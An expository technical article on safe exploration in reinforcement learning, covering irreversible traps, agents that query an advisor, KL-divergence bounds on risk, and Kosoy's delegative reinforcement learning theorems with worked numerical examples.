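# Bounding a learning agent's probability of unsafe actions relative to an advisor

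## Why a learning agent needs an advisor to avoid irreversible mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to behave by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and gradually favouring actions that have led to high rewards. This requires trying things out, but an agent should not try some actions even once, because they cause harm, such as a fatal crash in a self-driving car, that good behaviour afterwards cannot make up for.

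Safe exploration is the study of how to learn under this constraint. One approach gives the agent an advisor, which is a person or an already trusted policy that can choose actions in the agent's place. Several papers prove upper bounds on the probability that such an agent ever takes an irreparable action, usually relative to the advisor's own risk of taking one.

### Agents, environments and beliefs

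At each time step the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, normally scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The history is everything that has happened so far. A policy turns a history into probabilities for the next action. A world-model turns a history and an action into probabilities for the next observation and reward, and the true environment has the same form. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) lets these probabilities depend on the entire history, whereas much other work assumes a Markov decision process, where only the current state matters.

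A policy π and an environment ν together fix the probability of every history h of n steps:

P(h) = ∏ₖ π(aₖ | history before step k) · ν(oₖ, rₖ | history before step k, aₖ), for k = 1 to n.

The agent seeks reward over time. With a discount factor γ just below 1, a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as one now. The agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, so γ = 0.9999 gives a horizon of 10,000 steps. Rewards beyond it still count, with about 37% of the total weight. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines the horizon more strictly, as the first step after which at most a chosen fraction of the weight remains. For a fraction of 1% and the same γ, that is about 46,000 steps. Other papers use a fixed number of steps T.

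Regret is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of a reference policy's, where the reference is either the best possible policy or the advisor's policy. Formally, an agent is usually said to learn if its total regret over T steps grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret), so that its average regret per step goes to zero. If total regret grows in proportion to T, the average does not go to zero, and the agent has not learned in this sense.

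Many agents in this literature hold explicit beliefs. They start with a list of world-models and a prior weight on each. After each observation, they multiply each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that observation, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior. For example, if two models start at 50% each and assigned the latest observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights are 75% and 25%.

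The procedure can only favour models on its list. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability, meaning that the truth is on the list, for both the environment and the advisor's policy. How strong this assumption is depends on the list. They point to the set of all world-models that a computer could in a certain sense approximate. This set is so broad that the assumption is nearly harmless, but no one can guarantee that the posterior is feasible to compute. A short finite list makes computation easy but is much less likely to include a true model of the world.

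### Two environments that an agent cannot tell apart in time

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of why exploration can be hopeless. The agent has two actions, a and b, and starts in a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves permanently to another state, where the reward is always 0. That state is a trap, meaning a state from which the agent can never regain the long-run value it has lost. A second environment has the same structure, but with the roles of a and b exchanged.

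Suppose the agent does not know which of the two environments it is in, and chooses a on its first step with probability p. If b is fatal, the agent falls into the trap on that step with probability 1−p and loses at least T−1 of the T available units of reward. If a is fatal, the same happens with probability p. The expected regrets in the two environments therefore sum to at least T−1, so one of them is at least (T−1)/2. Over 10,000 steps, that is about 5,000 units, or half the available reward, and the loss grows linearly with T.

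The argument depends on the agent's design only through p. A better learning rule or more computing power doesn't help, because the only experiment that distinguishes the environments may be fatal. After one step, the agent does learn which environment it is in. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an untried action may lead to either lasting high reward or lasting low reward, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

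One might answer that a cautious agent should do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, examine that option by giving the agent a known-safe action, abstaining, which always pays 0. The alternative, committing, pays at most 1 and can lose without limit. They prove that abstaining is enough for sublinear regret when situations come independently from one fixed distribution, committing pays off in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a bounded rate as situations become less familiar. (The bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions that describe a situation.)

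The option to abstain is not enough in the following pair of environments, where every situation lies at distance T from anything familiar. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 1−LT in the second, where L is the rate at which reward can change with distance. An agent that never commits loses T units of reward in the first environment, but an agent that commits even once loses LT−1 in the second. Abstaining reveals nothing about the reward for committing, so the agent cannot learn which environment it is in by waiting.

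Some irreversible actions are harmless. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee. It calls an environment recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. An environment that doesn't meet this condition contains traps.

### Assuming the problem away

Most theory in the field does not address traps. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) observed that existing exploration guarantees relied on ergodicity, the assumption that some policy leads from any state to any other, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Under that assumption, an agent can safely visit the states it has visited least. But a robot helicopter that explores this way crashes, and no policy can get it flying again. Moldovan and Abbeel concluded that most physical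 systems would break before completing any reasonable amount of exploration. Thirteen years later, Liaw and Plaut still describe nearly all theory of sequential decisions as assuming that errors are recoverable.

The other common approach is to divide time into episodes, and Kosoy distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, which is reasonable for a simulator or a board game but not for surgery on a patient. In the second, the environment doesn't reset, and researchers instead compare the agent in each episode with the best policy from its current state. An agent that has destroyed everything of value then scores perfectly from the next episode on, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy adds that, for sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense eventually enter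 every trap they encounter, because they never fully stop exploring at random.

Cohen and colleagues turned that remark into a theorem for very general environments. The theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that the agent's value approaches the best value available from its present position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent in a trap meets it automatically. They also assume that the true environment offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Under these conditions, any given event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible, with probability 1.

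An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to try everything infinitely often. If it gave up on some course of action after finitely many tries, it would do badly in a computable environment that matches everything seen so far but in which one more try brings maximal reward forever. If destruction remains possible, with probability at least ε per attempt, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1% and 500 attempts, that is below 0.7%.

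The wording "or becomes inaccessible" allows for an agent that avoids destruction, although the paper regards a real-world agent that can no longer even destroy itself as incapacitated. The theorem concerns the consequences of full exploration, and it covers only agents that refuse to rule out any computable environment. An agent that starts with more knowledge, or accepts less than optimal performance, can avoid those consequences.

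Kosoy concludes that the agent needs prior knowledge, and that this knowledge already exists for any task a person can do. The difficulty is transferring it to the agent. Designers can try to write it as a formal specification, which is hard when much of it is intuitive, or they can put a person in the loop.

### The advisor protocol

With an advisor present, each time step goes like this:

1. The agent observes the current state.
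2. It decides, from the history so far, whether to query the advisor.
3. If it queries, the advisor chooses an action by its own policy, and that action takes effect exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees which action it was.
4. If it does not query, the agent chooses an action itself.
5. The environment moves to its next state, and the agent updates its beliefs about the environment. It updates its beliefs about the advisor only after a query.

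In Kosoy's protocol and in Cohen and Hutter's, the advisor acts in the agent's place. In Plaut and colleagues' protocol, the advisor shows what it would do and the agent then acts, normally by copying it. This makes little difference when counting risk and queries.

A single query solves the two-environment example if the advisor knows which action is safe. The agent queries on step 1, sees a or b, and repeats that action forever with no regret. Without the advisor, the agent could learn which action is safe only by trying one and risking its survival.

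The theorems differ in what they require of the advisor, but in general it has to act safely itself. It does not have to recognise when someone else is about to do something dangerous, which Cohen and Hutter see as an advantage over schemes in which a person watches the agent and intervenes. A disastrous sequence of actions may be so long and strange that no human would stumble into it, and for the same reason no human overseer would spot it under way. The advisor also does not have to be the best performer available. It might be a pilot if the task is flying, or an older program with a good safety record and mediocre results.

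Liaw and Plaut object that a human supervisor for each system may not be feasible as the number of deployed systems grows. The agent therefore has to query less and less, which adds risk.

### The risk of always deferring

Consider an agent that queries on every step. It does whatever the advisor does, so it inherits the advisor's risk, and advisors are rarely perfect. Let q be the probability that the advisor commits an irreparable act on a given step, given that none has occurred before. The chance of getting through H steps is (1−q)ᴴ, and the probability of at least one such act is

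1 − (1−q)ᴴ.

With q = 10⁻⁶ and H = 10,000, this is 0.995%. For small risks, it is close to qH, which is 1% here. The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each q is conditional on survival so far. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the same chain rule, but lets the risk vary from step to step and defines overall safety as the product of the per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe.

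The baseline risk is 1%. A protocol of this kind can promise zero risk only if it assumes a perfect advisor or an agent that is more careful than its advisor. The theorems all concern how much risk the agent adds when it begins to act for itself. If the agent made all 10,000 decisions alone, and its actions were ten times as risky as the advisor's, at 10⁻⁵ per step, the total risk would be about 9.5%.

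### Risk per step, risk over the horizon, regret and queries

Four quantities appear in these results, and a good value for one can hide a terrible value for another.

An agent's risk of catastrophe on each step can go to zero as the horizon T grows, even while its risk over the whole run approaches 1. If the risk per step is 1/√T, then at T = 10,000 it is 1%, and the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If the risk per step is 1/T^1.5, then at T = 10,000 it is one in a million, and the total risk is about 1% and keeps falling as T grows. This is why Plaut and colleagues ask for subconstant regret when regret measures the chance of catastrophe. Total regret must then go to zero as the horizon grows, whereas ordinary learning theory requires this only of the average regret per step.

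Regret measures lost reward, which is different from safety. With at most one unit of reward per step, a robot that wrecks itself ten steps before the end of a 10,000-step run loses at most ten units, or 0.1% of the maximum. An agent can also be safe and have high regret. Kosoy gives the example of a bandit, a problem with only one state, in which every action is safe, so even an advisor that picks at random is perfectly safe. An agent that always defers to this advisor runs no risk, but its regret relative to the optimal policy grows linearly because it never settles on the best action. The choice of baseline matters here, since the same agent has no regret relative to the advisor's policy.

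Queries take up human attention. The agent that always defers adds no risk but makes 10,000 queries. Plaut and colleagues keep regret and queries as separate objectives because, they argue, nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. They require both to grow more slowly than T. The 2024 paper proves that, in general, an agent whose queries grow this slowly can be nearly certain to cause catastrophe, so the later theorems need extra assumptions to rule this out.

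### How far an event's probability can move

The KL divergence provides a general way to compare the agent's risk with the advisor's without defining the unsafe event in advance. It measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, measured in nats.

Let P be the distribution over whole histories when the agent acts, and Q the distribution when the advisor acts on every step in the same environment. Suppose the divergence of P from Q is at most K. Let E be any event that depends on the history, with probability p under the agent and q under the advisor. Then

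p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

The inequality is a special case of a result that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves in two steps.

The first step is to throw away everything in the history except whether E happened. Discarding detail can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so the divergence between what remains, two weighted coins with probabilities p and q, is also at most K:

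p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ K.

The left side expands to p ln(1/q) + (1−p) ln(1/(1−q)) + [p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)]. The middle term is never negative, and the bracket is at least −ln 2, with equality at p = 1/2. Hence p ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ K, and rearranging gives the bound.

The ln 2 makes the formula crude when K is small. One can instead solve the coin inequality numerically for the largest p it allows, and the difference is considerable:

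| Advisor's probability q | K in nats | Simple bound on p | Largest p by numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 15.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 17.2% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 36.8% | 35.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 5.0% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 5.1% | 0.16% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 12.3% | 9.5% |

Here q is the advisor's probability over the whole horizon, so the 1% rows correspond to the always-defer baseline. At K = 1 the simple formula is close to exact, and a single nat spread over 10,000 steps can let the probability rise from 1% to about 36%. The bound also tightens only logarithmically as q falls, so an event that is ten thousand times rarer under the advisor gets a bound only three times smaller.

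The horizon affects the bound through K. The environment's factors cancel in the ratio P/Q, leaving only the two policies. The divergence over histories is therefore the expected sum of the per-step divergences between the agent's action probabilities and the advisor's, along histories that the agent generates. Every step can add to this sum unless the agent is certain to query, so even small per-step divergences accumulate over a long horizon.

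A small K is sufficient for safety but far from necessary. Suppose the advisor takes its usual action 99.9% of the time and the agent always takes it. This adds 0.001 nats to K per step, or 10 nats over 10,000 steps. With q = 1%, the simple bound then exceeds 1 and is useless, even though the agent is only slightly more consistent than its advisor.

For the same reason, published divergences can't always be used directly as K. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), on the fine-tuning of language models, defines the divergence between two policies as an expectation over the states that the trained policy reaches. If this is read as an average per state, it must be multiplied by the number of steps to give K.

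The inequality also requires K to be measured from the advisor itself, not from a learned copy, which is a different policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly substituting a copy can fail. Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action, but its copy takes that action 0.5% of the time because it has not seen enough to rule it out. The divergence of the trusted policy from the copy is only about 0.005 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the copy has zero divergence from the copy but infinite divergence from the trusted policy.

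## An advisor that rarely errs: the bound in delegative inverse reinforcement learning

An agent that always defers has the same risk as its advisor and never uses what it observes. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017), a research post with full proofs, describes an agent that defers less over time. The advisor may make any mistake, even a fatal one, but worse mistakes must be less likely.

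### Only the advisor sees the reward

In this setting the agent receives observations but no reward. The advisor knows the environment and the goal, but the agent knows neither. To learn the goal, the agent has to work backwards from the advisor's choices to a reward that would explain them, which is why the name includes "inverse". Each of the agent's hypotheses therefore specifies an environment, a reward function and an advisor's policy.

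The theorem measures mistakes by the long-run value they lose. Let V be the highest expected discounted reward still attainable, and Q(a) the highest attainable after taking action a. Kosoy scales both so that 1 means full reward on every remaining step. The loss of an action is

L(a) = V − Q(a).

With a horizon H of 1,000 steps, an action that wastes one step's reward and does no further harm has a loss of about 0.001, while an action that permanently reduces the reward from its maximum to zero has a loss of 1.

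### The soft maximum

Kosoy calls an advisor β-rational if, in every situation and for every action a,

P(advisor takes a) ≤ e^(−β·L(a)) × P(advisor takes its most likely action).

β is the sharpness of the advisor's preferences. The standard example is a soft maximum, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β·Q(a)) and meets the condition with equality. The condition also implies that the advisor's most likely action is optimal, because if that action had a positive loss, its probability would have to be smaller than itself.

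The same β limits both trivial and fatal mistakes. With H = 1,000 and β = 100, the advisor can be barely competent at everyday work but must almost never cause a disaster. It may waste a step's reward 90% as often as it acts optimally, since e^(−0.1) is about 0.90, but its chance of stepping into a trap with a loss of 1 is at most e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

### The theorem and its rate

Kosoy assumes a countable list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and an advisor that is β-rational in each of them, with β growing faster than H^(2/3) as the horizon H grows. Kosoy proves that some family of policies, one for each horizon, has an expected reward that approaches the best achievable as H goes to infinity, whichever hypothesis is true. The same holds for an agent that maximises expected reward under any prior that gives positive probability to every hypothesis.

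For a finite list of N equally weighted hypotheses and a set of |A| actions, the proof contains an explicit bound. As a fraction of the total value, and averaged over the hypotheses,

regret ≤ C·H^(2/3)/β + (N−1)/H^(1/3),

where C is about 1 + 7.4·|A|³·ln N.

Multiplying by H gives regret in units of reward. If β grows at least in proportion to H, total regret is of order H^(2/3), or n^(2/3) in the usual notation for n steps. β grows this fast, for instance, when the advisor applies a soft maximum of fixed sharpness to the next reward and nothing else matters. If β grows only slightly faster than H^(2/3), total regret is only slightly sublinear.

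A bound on regret also bounds the probability of entering a trap, because traps cause large losses. An agent that enters a trap with a loss of 1 during the first H steps loses at least 1/e (about 37%) of the total value. The probability of doing so is therefore at most e (about 2.7) times the regret.

### How the proof works

The agent in Kosoy's proof starts with equal weights on the N hypotheses and updates them after every observation, including every action it sees the advisor take. It discards any hypothesis whose weight falls to H^(−1/3) or below. Then it computes each action's expected loss under the hypotheses that remain. If the smallest expected loss is below

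ε = 1/(β·H^(1/3)),

the agent takes that action. Otherwise it queries.

Each step on which the agent acts alone adds less than ε to the expected loss. The discounted number of steps is about H, so together these steps add at most about H·ε = H^(2/3)/β.

For the queries, Kosoy uses an argument about information. The agent asks only when every action has an expected loss of at least ε. In that case no action is good under all the remaining hypotheses, so the advisor's choice depends on which of them is true, and seeing it teaches the agent something. Kosoy shows that an average query yields at least a constant times (β·ε)², which is H^(−2/3), nats of information. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N nats, so the expected number of queries over all time is at most about

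20·|A|²·ln N·H^(2/3).

Each query also adds little to the expected loss. The advisor makes a mistake of size L with probability at most e^(−βL), so it adds at most L·e^(−βL) to the expected loss. This product is largest at L = 1/β, where it equals 1/(eβ). Summed over the actions, the expected loss from one query is at most |A|/(eβ), and all the queries together add at most a constant times H^(2/3)/β.

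The remaining possibility is that the agent discards the true hypothesis after a run of misleading evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability of this is at most (N−1)/H^(1/3), which is the last term of the bound.

A reader explains the exponent 2/3 in a comment under the post. If the agent used the threshold 1/(β·H^(1/x)), the loss from its own actions would be about H^(1−1/x)/β and the loss from queries about H^(2/x)/β. A lower threshold reduces the first loss and raises the second, and the two grow at the same rate, H^(2/3), when x = 3.

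The constants are large. With two actions and two hypotheses, C is about 42, and the bound on queries is about 55·H^(2/3). At H = 1,000 the bound is about 5,500 queries, which is more than the number of steps in the horizon. The bound drops below H only when H exceeds about 171,000. The constants come from chaining several inequalities, so they are probably far from tight.

If the list of hypotheses is infinite, the agent considers only the first few and admits more as the horizon grows. It still approaches the optimum under each hypothesis, but no single convergence rate holds for all of them. Kosoy notes that the rate depends on the prior and leaves studying this for later work.

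### Can the advisor itself fall into the trap?

Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, objected in a comment on the post that a soft maximum gives every action some probability, so the advisor might enter the trap while the agent is relying on it for protection.

Kosoy agreed that the probability is positive but replied that it goes to zero as the horizon grows, because β has to grow as well. In her three-action example, action 0 leads to a trap with zero reward forever, action 1 gives no reward and changes nothing, and action 2 gives a reward of 1. With H = 1,000 and β = 100, which is right at the edge of the theorem's condition, the advisor picks action 2 about 52.5% of the time, action 1 about 47.5% of the time, and action 0 with negligible probability.

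In the same example, the advisor earns little more than half of the available reward, so an agent that deferred to it forever would earn only that much. Kosoy's agent instead watches the advisor until it can identify the action the advisor favours, then takes that action on every step and earns almost all of the reward.

However, an agent that simply counted the advisor's choices would need about 2,200 queries to identify the favourite, telling 52.5% from 47.5% with a 1% chance of error. That is again more than the horizon. At H = 10⁹ and β = 10⁶ the preference is much weaker and the agent would need about 22 million queries, but that is only 2% of the horizon. So when an advisor only just satisfies the condition, the need for on the order of H^(2/3) queries is real, whatever one thinks of the constants.

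Another objection in the discussion was that any possibility of an infinitely bad action would make the agent ask every time. Kosoy answered that no loss in her framework is infinite. Rewards are bounded and discounted, so the loss from a trap is at most 1, and the agent is designed to accept a small enough chance of one.

The objection was then restated in terms of regret. If the advisor enters a trap with some fixed probability p, the agent loses about p·H units of reward over a horizon H, so its regret grows linearly with H. Kosoy replied that this is true of a single policy run over increasingly long horizons. Her theorem concerns a family of policies, for both the advisor and the agent, in which p shrinks as H grows.

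The reply is correct, but it relies on a condition that is hard for an advisor to meet. Suppose a person presses the wrong key once in a billion steps, however much is at stake. If the wrong key is fatal, that person's β can never exceed about 20.7, since e^(−20.7) is about 10⁻⁹. The theorem needs β to grow with the horizon, so it stops applying when the horizon is long enough. An advisor satisfies the condition at long horizons only if it becomes exponentially more careful as the stakes rise. People do take more care when more is at stake, but their slips of the hand and lapses of attention probably don't decline nearly that fast.

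### From the advisor's risk to the agent's

In a February 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen announced a theorem about imitating an advisor. His agent asks for help when plausible models of the advisor disagree. Kosoy commented that she had used the same method in her work on delegation. Cohen asked what her theorems imply about a trap that the advisor enters with probability 10⁻⁹. She agreed that the published theorem for her later setting, where the agent sees the reward, gives no bound for such a trap. She then pointed to the soft condition of 2017, which doesn't require any action's probability to be exactly zero.

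Cohen explained that he cared most about the ratio between the agent's risk and the advisor's, in a case where the programmers can't tell the agent in advance how likely the advisor is to err. Kosoy answered that her agent does need to know β to achieve the best regret bound. (It appears in the threshold ε.) She then gave this comparison:

- the advisor takes an unsafe action on a given round with probability at most roughly e^(−β);
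- the agent takes one over a horizon of H = 1/(1−γ) steps with probability at most roughly H^(2/3)/β.

The agent's bound is related to the advisor's risk, but not by a fixed ratio. Halving the bound requires doubling β, which squares the advisor's risk. For example, an advisor that errs once in 10⁹ rounds would have to improve to once in 10¹⁸.

For H = 1,000, H^(2/3) is 100. Bounding the agent's risk at 1% then requires β = 10,000, so the advisor's risk per round has to be at most e^(−10,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. No one could verify a risk that small for a person or a program. If the advisor's risk is instead 10⁻⁹, β is 20.7, and the bound on the agent's risk reaches 100% at about 94 steps, beyond which it gives no information.

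| Advisor's risk per round | β | Agent's bound reaches 1% at | Agent's bound reaches 100% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | less than one step | 18 steps |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | less than one step | 94 steps |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 3 steps | 3,500 steps |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2,303 | 110 steps | 110,000 steps |
| 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 10,000 | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent that always deferred to the advisor in the second row would have a total risk of about one in a million over 1,000 steps.

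Kosoy's comparison, an informal remark in a discussion, omits the constants, and so does the table. The full inequality in the 2017 proof is weaker. For two actions, two hypotheses, H = 1,000 and β = 10,000, it allows regret of 42% from the first term and 10% from the second, while the version without constants gives 1%. Multiplying by e to convert regret into risk brings the total above 100%, so for these values the inequality places no limit on the risk.

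### Which condition on β holds

One of Kosoy's comments in the same thread seems to contradict her theorem. She suggests that designers who don't know β can set it as a function of the discount factor, and gives a range in which 1/β goes to zero but stays larger than (1−γ)^(2/3). In terms of the horizon H, β would have to grow more slowly than H^(2/3), but the theorem requires it to grow faster than that.

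The original post supports the theorem's version. Its main statement, the last line of its proof and Kosoy's replies to Everitt all have β growing faster than H^(2/3). The proof requires this, because otherwise H^(2/3)/β would not go to zero. In the range given in the comment, that term goes to infinity, and so does the risk estimate Kosoy gave a few comments later, so the comment most likely has the inequality reversed.

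Her suggestion can still work with a different range. Suppose the advisor has a fixed but unknown sensitivity to each unit of reward, so that its true β is an unknown multiple of H. The designers can have the agent assume a β that grows faster than H^(2/3) but more slowly than H, such as H^0.8. For long enough horizons, the assumed β is below the true one, and the theorem applies because an advisor that is β-rational for a high β is also β-rational for any lower one. But as Kosoy says of the general approach, the designers learn only how fast regret eventually vanishes, not how large it could be for any particular horizon.

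### A loose bound and a dangerous agent

The agent can be unlikely to destroy anything even when the bound is above 100%. In the earlier pair of environments, one of two actions is fatal and the agent doesn't know which. Suppose the advisor takes the fatal one with probability 10⁻⁹, and H is 1,000. The agent from Kosoy's proof queries on the first step, because each action has an expected loss of about one half. After it sees the advisor's choice, its weight on the hypothesis that this action is fatal is 10⁻⁹, far below the cutoff of 0.1. It therefore discards that hypothesis and repeats the action forever.

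The agent's total risk is 10⁻⁹, however long it runs. This is a thousandth of the risk if the advisor had acted alone for 1,000 steps, because the agent was exposed to the advisor's possible error only once. The shorthand bound for the same case is 100/20.7, or about 480%.

The bound is so weak partly because it must hold for every advisor with the same β. With β = 20.7 and H = 1,000, an advisor may waste a step's reward 98% as often as it acts optimally, which makes its preferences very hard to infer. And since the bound comes from regret, a thousand small inefficiencies count the same as one disaster.

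The two thresholds in the proof imply something more useful about large mistakes. As long as the true hypothesis is on the agent's list, its weight is above H^(−1/3), so an action whose true loss is L has an expected loss of more than L/H^(1/3). The agent acts alone only when the expected loss is below 1/(β·H^(1/3)), and L must therefore be less than 1/β. With β = 20.7, none of the agent's own actions can cost more than about 5% of the long-run value, at any horizon. (Many such losses could still add up.)

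A fatal action can then happen only if the advisor takes it during a query or the agent has already discarded the true hypothesis. At this β, the advisor adds very little to the risk. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most 10% for two hypotheses at H = 1,000, averaged over the two, and a more reliable advisor would not lower this bound. The bound grows with the number of hypotheses and shrinks only inversely with the cube root of the horizon, so a designer who wanted a usable guarantee from this proof would do better to start with the cutoff than with β.

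### What the advisor has to know

This analysis assumes that the advisor knows the true environment, because β-rationality depends on actual losses, not the advisor's beliefs about them. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistic but argues that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, for the same reason that no agent can solve the two-environment example without help.

She therefore proves a second version, for an advisor that is β-rational relative to its own beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, meaning that things the advisor considers 10% likely are true 10% of the time, then in the long run the agent does as well as the policy that is best according to the advisor's beliefs. The agent inherits the advisor's mistakes as well as its knowledge, so the theorem offers no protection against a dangerous action that the advisor is confident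 is harmless.

The theorem also allows for an advisor that becomes corrupt, for example because the agent manipulates it or someone tampers with the channel between them. Some near-optimal policy must avoid corruption, with probability approaching 1, for much longer than the horizon. Until it is corrupted, the advisor must also act as if corruption would put the worst possible policy in control. Kosoy considers this aversion to corruption much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs, the agent might have learned enough to notice it and continue without the advisor.

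*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a follow-up from October 2017, describes the original demands on the advisor as "rather strong", in particular the demand that its most likely action be optimal. An agent that cannot see the reward has little besides the advisor's actions to learn the goal from. The follow-up relaxes the demand by letting the agent see the reward.

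## An advisor that never enters traps: delegative reinforcement learning

In delegative reinforcement learning, the advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, but it can otherwise be mediocre, as long as it occasionally takes the right action. The soft-maximum advisor, by contrast, could make any mistake if it did so rarely enough, but it had to favour the optimal action.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* contains the first version of the theorem. Kosoy published a version with more explicit bounds in 2019. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which funded the work, announced the later version in *New paper* (2019) and listed it for a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

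### What makes an advisor sane

Because the agent can now see the reward, it needs the advisor only to show which actions are safe. In the 2019 theorem, the agent knows each state's reward in advance and is uncertain only about how actions change the state and how the advisor behaves. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states (a later section covers infinite state spaces).

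Let V⁰(s) be the best long-run value attainable from state s as the horizon goes to infinity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let Q⁰(s, a) be the best attainable after taking action a there. An action enters a trap if Q⁰(s, a) is less than V⁰(s). Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state,

- it never takes an action that enters a trap, and
- it takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε.

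"Optimal" here means optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

The first condition ignores temporary losses altogether. An action that wastes 1,000 steps is acceptable, because 1,000 steps are a vanishing share of a long enough horizon. But the condition has no tolerance for permanent losses, even very unlikely ones. If an action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin and another action carries none, the first one enters a trap by this definition, and a sane advisor's probability of taking it must be exactly zero. (If every available action carries the same risk, none of them counts as entering a trap.)

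The second condition is much easier to meet. An advisor with ε = 0.1 may idle harmlessly almost 90% of the time. The condition can't be dropped entirely, because the agent learns that an action is safe by seeing the advisor take it. If the advisor never took the best action, the agent couldn't tell it apart from a trap. Kosoy has suggested that the advisor might instead sometimes take an action that is good enough. The guarantee would then compare the agent with the best policy made up of such actions.

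The 2017 version also allows for corrupt states, in which the advisor and the reward signal stop being reliable. It assumes that the advisor never risks entering one and that some near-optimal action also avoids them. The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single state that gives zero reward forever, which makes corruption another trap for the agent.

A proof in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state. Cohen suspected in a comment on it that the result therefore applies only to ergodic environments, but the assumption is much weaker than ergodicity. In the earlier two-environment example, the agent can reach the trap from the start and can't get back, so the assumption holds even though the environment isn't ergodic.

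### Acting only where the advisor might

The agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each of which combines a model of the environment with a model of the advisor. Kosoy's algorithm then works like this:

1. At the start of each interval of ℓ steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current weights. (This is known as posterior sampling.)
2. On each step, it looks up the action that is optimal under that hypothesis.
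3. If every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking this action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates the weights on the new state and, after a delegation, on the advisor's action.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the rest.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates when none does.

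As long as the true hypothesis survives, the agent can't enter a trap by its own action. Because step 3 includes the true hypothesis, the agent takes an action itself only if the real advisor might take it, and a sane advisor never takes an action that enters a trap. The test doesn't assess danger, so even if every hypothesis about the environment implies that an action is harmless, the agent won't take it unless it believes the advisor might.

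In the two-environment example, each hypothesis recommends an action that the advisor would never take if the other were true. Whichever one the agent draws, it therefore delegates once and then knows which environment it is in.

A reader asked Kosoy whether the agent takes only actions it has already seen the advisor take in the same state. She replied that it generalizes, because an observation in one state can refute a hypothesis about many others. If the agent required an exact match, the number of delegations it needed would grow with the number of states. The bound for her algorithm depends instead on the number of hypotheses.

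### Discarding the true hypothesis

Without step 5, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a trillion could block an action as effectively as one with a weight of one half. The agent would keep delegating because of hypotheses it had almost ruled out. The threshold η lets it ignore them, which introduces the risk of an unsafe action.

Suppose an action is fatal under one hypothesis and safe under another, and the only evidence comes from an instrument that is right 90% of the time. Once wrong readings outnumber right ones by three, the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/730, or about 0.14%. With η = 1%, the agent discards it and can then take the fatal action. The chance that wrong readings get three ahead before right readings do is also 1/730.

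The two numbers agree because the weights are calibrated. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.14% is true 0.14% of the time, averaged over the possible truths. So whenever the agent discards a hypothesis, the probability that it was the true one is at most η. It can discard at most N−1 hypotheses before only one remains, which gives

P(the agent ever discards the true hypothesis) ≤ η(N−1).

The horizon doesn't appear in this bound. For a given η, it covers the agent's whole existence, whether that is a thousand steps or a trillion. It also bounds the probability of ever entering a trap, since the advisor never enters one and the agent can't while the true hypothesis survives. (Discarding the truth isn't always fatal. It may only leave the agent with a bad but harmless plan.)

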